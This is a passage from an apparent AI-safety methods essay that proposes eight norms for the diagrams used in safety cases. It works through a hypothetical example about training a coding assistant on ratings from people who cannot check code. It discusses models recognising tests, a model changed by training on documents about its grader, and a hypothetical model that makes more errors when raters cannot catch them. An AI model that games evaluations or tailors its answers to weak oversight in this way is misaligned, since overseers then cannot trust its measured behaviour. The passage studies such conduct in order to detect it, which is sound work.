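There is less evidence on preregistration. Feeney and colleagues argue that filing a diagram early stops researchers from fitting it to the data they have. This is sensible, but they don't cite a study that measured the effect on diagrams. Researchers could measure it by asking a random half of teams to file their diagrams in advance, then comparing how often each group's published analyses match their diagrams.

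For safety diagrams, the main lesson is that a form completed by the author and checked by nobody achieves little.

### Eight norms

Nobody has tested the following norms as a set. Each adapts one of epidemiology's remedies or responds to a failure in an earlier case.

1. State the claim and the decision it serves. A diagram that is good enough for exploratory research may be far too weak to justify a release, and reviewers couldn't tell which of these purposes DeepMind's safety case had. Writing this down takes a sentence or two, but it commits the developer. Researchers may object that they often draw a diagram before they know what it will be useful for. They can label it exploratory, as long as nobody later cites that version as grounds for a release.

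2. Say what a line means. Arrowheads don't show whether lines stand for causes, support or information, so the author has to write a short key and split up any drawing that mixes two kinds of line without distinguishing them. A key may not help ordinary readers much, since more detailed instructions made no difference to accuracy in Zheng and colleagues' pilot. It is more useful to critics, who can then hold the author to one meaning.

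3. List the omissions and justify them. A causal diagram with 12 variables and 29 arrows leaves out 37, which would take about six hours to justify at ten minutes each. An argument diagram has no fixed number of omissions, so the author should list ways the top claim could fail that have no box. People who have to give 37 reasons may well write "implausible" 37 times. It would be better to require a full justification only where an extra arrow would change the conclusion, and a single line for the rest.

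4. Show what nobody has measured. As Feeney and colleagues point out, a diagram restricted to measured variables can never reveal that an important one is missing. They also recommend a node for selection into the study. A safety diagram similarly needs to show which test results the developer kept, and often whether the model could recognise a test. This makes honest authors' diagrams look weaker than those of authors who hide the gaps. It can also become a formality, because something is always unmeasured. In Tennant and colleagues' survey, 29 diagrams had a generic unmeasured variable and 27 had a specific one. Authors should name the variable and estimate how strong its effect would have to be to overturn the claim.

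5. Date each version before the results arrive. Otherwise, reviewers can't tell whether the diagram guided the work or the author drew it to fit the results. Teams lose some flexibility, because if they learn something halfway through, they have to file a second version and keep the first. A determined developer could still file several diagrams and show only the one that fitted. An outside party should therefore hold all the versions and report how many there are.

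6. Say what observation would refute each part. Software can list the tests for a causal diagram, but the author of an argument diagram has to propose one for each claim. Tests cost money, and authors may choose ones that their claims are sure to pass. They should therefore also state the smallest problem each test could detect. For some claims no test is feasible, and "none" should be an acceptable answer, because a decision-maker needs to know which parts depend on judgement.

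7. Report departures from the diagram. TARGET's two columns would work well here, with what the diagram assumes in one and what happened in the other. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters would have needed an entry, since contractors could use the models without them for eleven months. Keeping the table up to date is a continuing expense, because systems change after release. Harsh enforcement could also tempt authors to delete awkward variables, although the dated versions would reveal this.

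8. Have an outsider redraw the diagram from the text. The outsider reads the written argument without seeing the drawing, draws what it implies, and compares the two line by line. The first stage of Ferguson and colleagues' protocol does much the same with published studies. In DeepMind's case, someone working from the text would probably have written a narrower top claim than the one in the box. The task could take a specialist several days, and a mismatch might be the specialist's own mistake, so two people should do it separately. If their drawings agree with each other but not with the developer's, the developer probably needs to correct the text or the drawing. Even a perfect match shows only that the text is clear, and both could still be wrong.

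### Secrecy and box-ticking

A complete safety diagram could be dangerous to publish. A list of omissions for a safeguard is also a list of possible ways around it, and a diagram of a training method may contain trade secrets. Tests may also need to be kept from the model. Højmark and colleagues changed o3's behaviour by training it on documents about its grader, so a public description of a planned test could affect a later model trained on it.

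A developer that keeps its diagram secret can still show when the diagram was made final by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one word in the file would almost certainly change the hash. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but a reviewer who later receives the file can use it to confirm that the developer hasn't altered the file since publishing the hash.

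In the public version, the developer should mark each hidden box "withheld" and give a reason, rather than remove the box. Readers can then see how much is missing, though they can't judge an arrow between two unnamed variables. A reviewer with full access has to judge those arrows, and should be free to say whether the hidden parts matter. Developers can also use secrecy as an excuse. Tennant and colleagues suggest that some health researchers don't share their diagrams because they lack confidence or fear criticism, and an AI company has the same motive with far more money at stake.

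The ARRIVE results suggest that box-ticking is the more likely problem. A reviewer can discourage it without reading every justification by picking a few omissions at random and asking for the evidence. If 7 of the 37 justifications in a 12-variable diagram are empty phrases, a random sample of five has about a 67% chance of including at least one, and a sample of ten about 91%. The developer can't prepare only its good justifications, because it doesn't know which omissions the reviewer will pick.

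Random checks catch empty reasons better than plausible but mistaken ones. They are also pointless if nothing happens after a bad result, so the reviewer needs to be able to send the diagram back before the decision is made.

### A diagram of training on human ratings

Suppose a team is training a coding assistant. A fixed version of the model answers a batch of tasks, people rate the answers, and the team trains the model on the ratings. The team has to decide whether people who can't check code are good enough raters. It claims that training on their ratings will give users more accurate answers.

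The diagram has six variables: what the user wants, the rater's knowledge, the task, the answer in training, the rating, and the answer in use. The rater's knowledge here includes any tools for checking the code. Arrows stand for causes, and there are six:

- what the user wants → rating
- rater's knowledge → rating
- task → rating
- answer in training → rating
- task → answer in training
- rating → answer in use

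Six variables make 15 pairs, so the team has nine omissions to justify:

| Pair without an arrow | What the omission asserts | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| User's wants, rater's knowledge | Users' wants don't affect who rates the answers | True if the team assigns raters at random |
| User's wants, task | What users want doesn't affect what they ask for | Implausible |
| User's wants, answer in training | The model has no other information about what the user wants | Reasonable if it sees only the task |
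| User's wants, answer in use | Wants affect later answers only through ratings | False if "the user" includes later users, who write their own requests |
| Rater's knowledge, task | Harder tasks don't go to better raters | True if the team assigns raters at random |
| Rater's knowledge, answer in training | The model doesn't tailor answers to what the rater can check | Needs a test |
| Rater's knowledge, answer in use | Raters affect the model only through ratings | False if they also write example answers |
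| Task, answer in use | The choice of tasks matters only through ratings | Implausible |
| Answer in training, answer in use | It doesn't matter which answer received a rating | False |

The last row shows the clearest mistake. Training on a high rating makes the model give more answers like the one that earned it, so the same rating on a different answer would have a different effect. An outsider redrawing the diagram would probably notice this, because a text that says "we trained the model to repeat highly rated answers" implies an arrow from the answer in training to the answer in use. For the same reason, the diagram needs an arrow from the task.

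Nobody can directly measure what the user wants, so the team marks that variable as unmeasured. Four of the nine omissions involve it, and the team can't test those four directly with data. It can still defend some of them through design choices, such as assigning raters at random.

The missing connection between the rater's knowledge and the answer in training matters most to the decision. If the model makes more mistakes when raters can't catch them, those raters will reward some of those mistakes. Even after the team adds the arrows the table calls for, the diagram still implies that the rater's knowledge and the answer in training are unrelated.

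To test the omission, the team randomly splits 400 coding tasks into two groups of 200. The rater can run tests on the code in one group but can only read it in the other. The team tells the model in its instructions which kind of rater it has, because it can't tailor its answers without some clue. Specialists who don't know which group an answer came from then check all 400 answers. Before starting, the team files the diagram and writes that a difference of more than two standard errors between the groups would show the omission was wrong.

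Suppose the specialists find errors in 10% of the answers when the rater can run tests and in 22% when the rater can't. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 200)

which is about 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. The difference of 12 points is therefore 3.3 standard errors. If the model didn't tailor its answers, chance would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand tests. The omission fails, and the team has to draw an arrow from the rater's knowledge to the answer in training.

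The mention of tests may have made the model more careful, so this result doesn't show that it was trying to deceive anyone. But the arrow belongs in the diagram either way, and it counts against relying on raters who can't check the code. The arrow also makes the rater's knowledge a confounder when estimating how much an answer's quality affects its rating. Before the test, adjusting for the task was enough, but now the analysis has to adjust for the rater's knowledge too.

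If the test had found no clear difference, the team would have had to report how large a difference it could have missed. With 200 tasks per group, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 10% to 20%. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 13%, the team would have needed about 1,800 tasks per group.

The test also depends on the team checking all the answers. The rating is a collider, because the answer and the rater's knowledge both affect it. If the team checks only highly rated answers, perhaps because it trains on those and has discarded the rest, this selection can create a difference even if the model treats all raters alike.

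Suppose 10% of the model's answers are wrong, regardless of who rates them. All raters give high ratings to 80% of the correct answers. Raters who can run tests give high ratings to only 10% of the wrong answers. Raters who can't run tests also give high ratings to 80% of the wrong answers, because those look just as good to them as correct ones.

| | Rater can run tests | Rater can't run tests |
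|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 180 | 180 |
| Correct answers with a high rating | 144 | 144 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong answers with a high rating | 2 | 16 |
| Error rate, all answers | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate, highly rated answers | 1.4% | 10% |

The error rates among the highly rated answers differ by more than three standard errors, so the team would reject a correct omission. The difference arises only because the raters who could run tests filtered out most of the errors in their group. Selection would also exaggerate a real difference. With these raters, true error rates of 10% and 22% would appear as 1.4% and 22%.

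The team can avoid both problems by having the specialists check the answers before anyone discards the low-rated ones. If those answers are already gone, the diagram needs a seventh variable for whether the team kept the answer, with an arrow from the rating, so that a reviewer can see why the comparison is unreliable.
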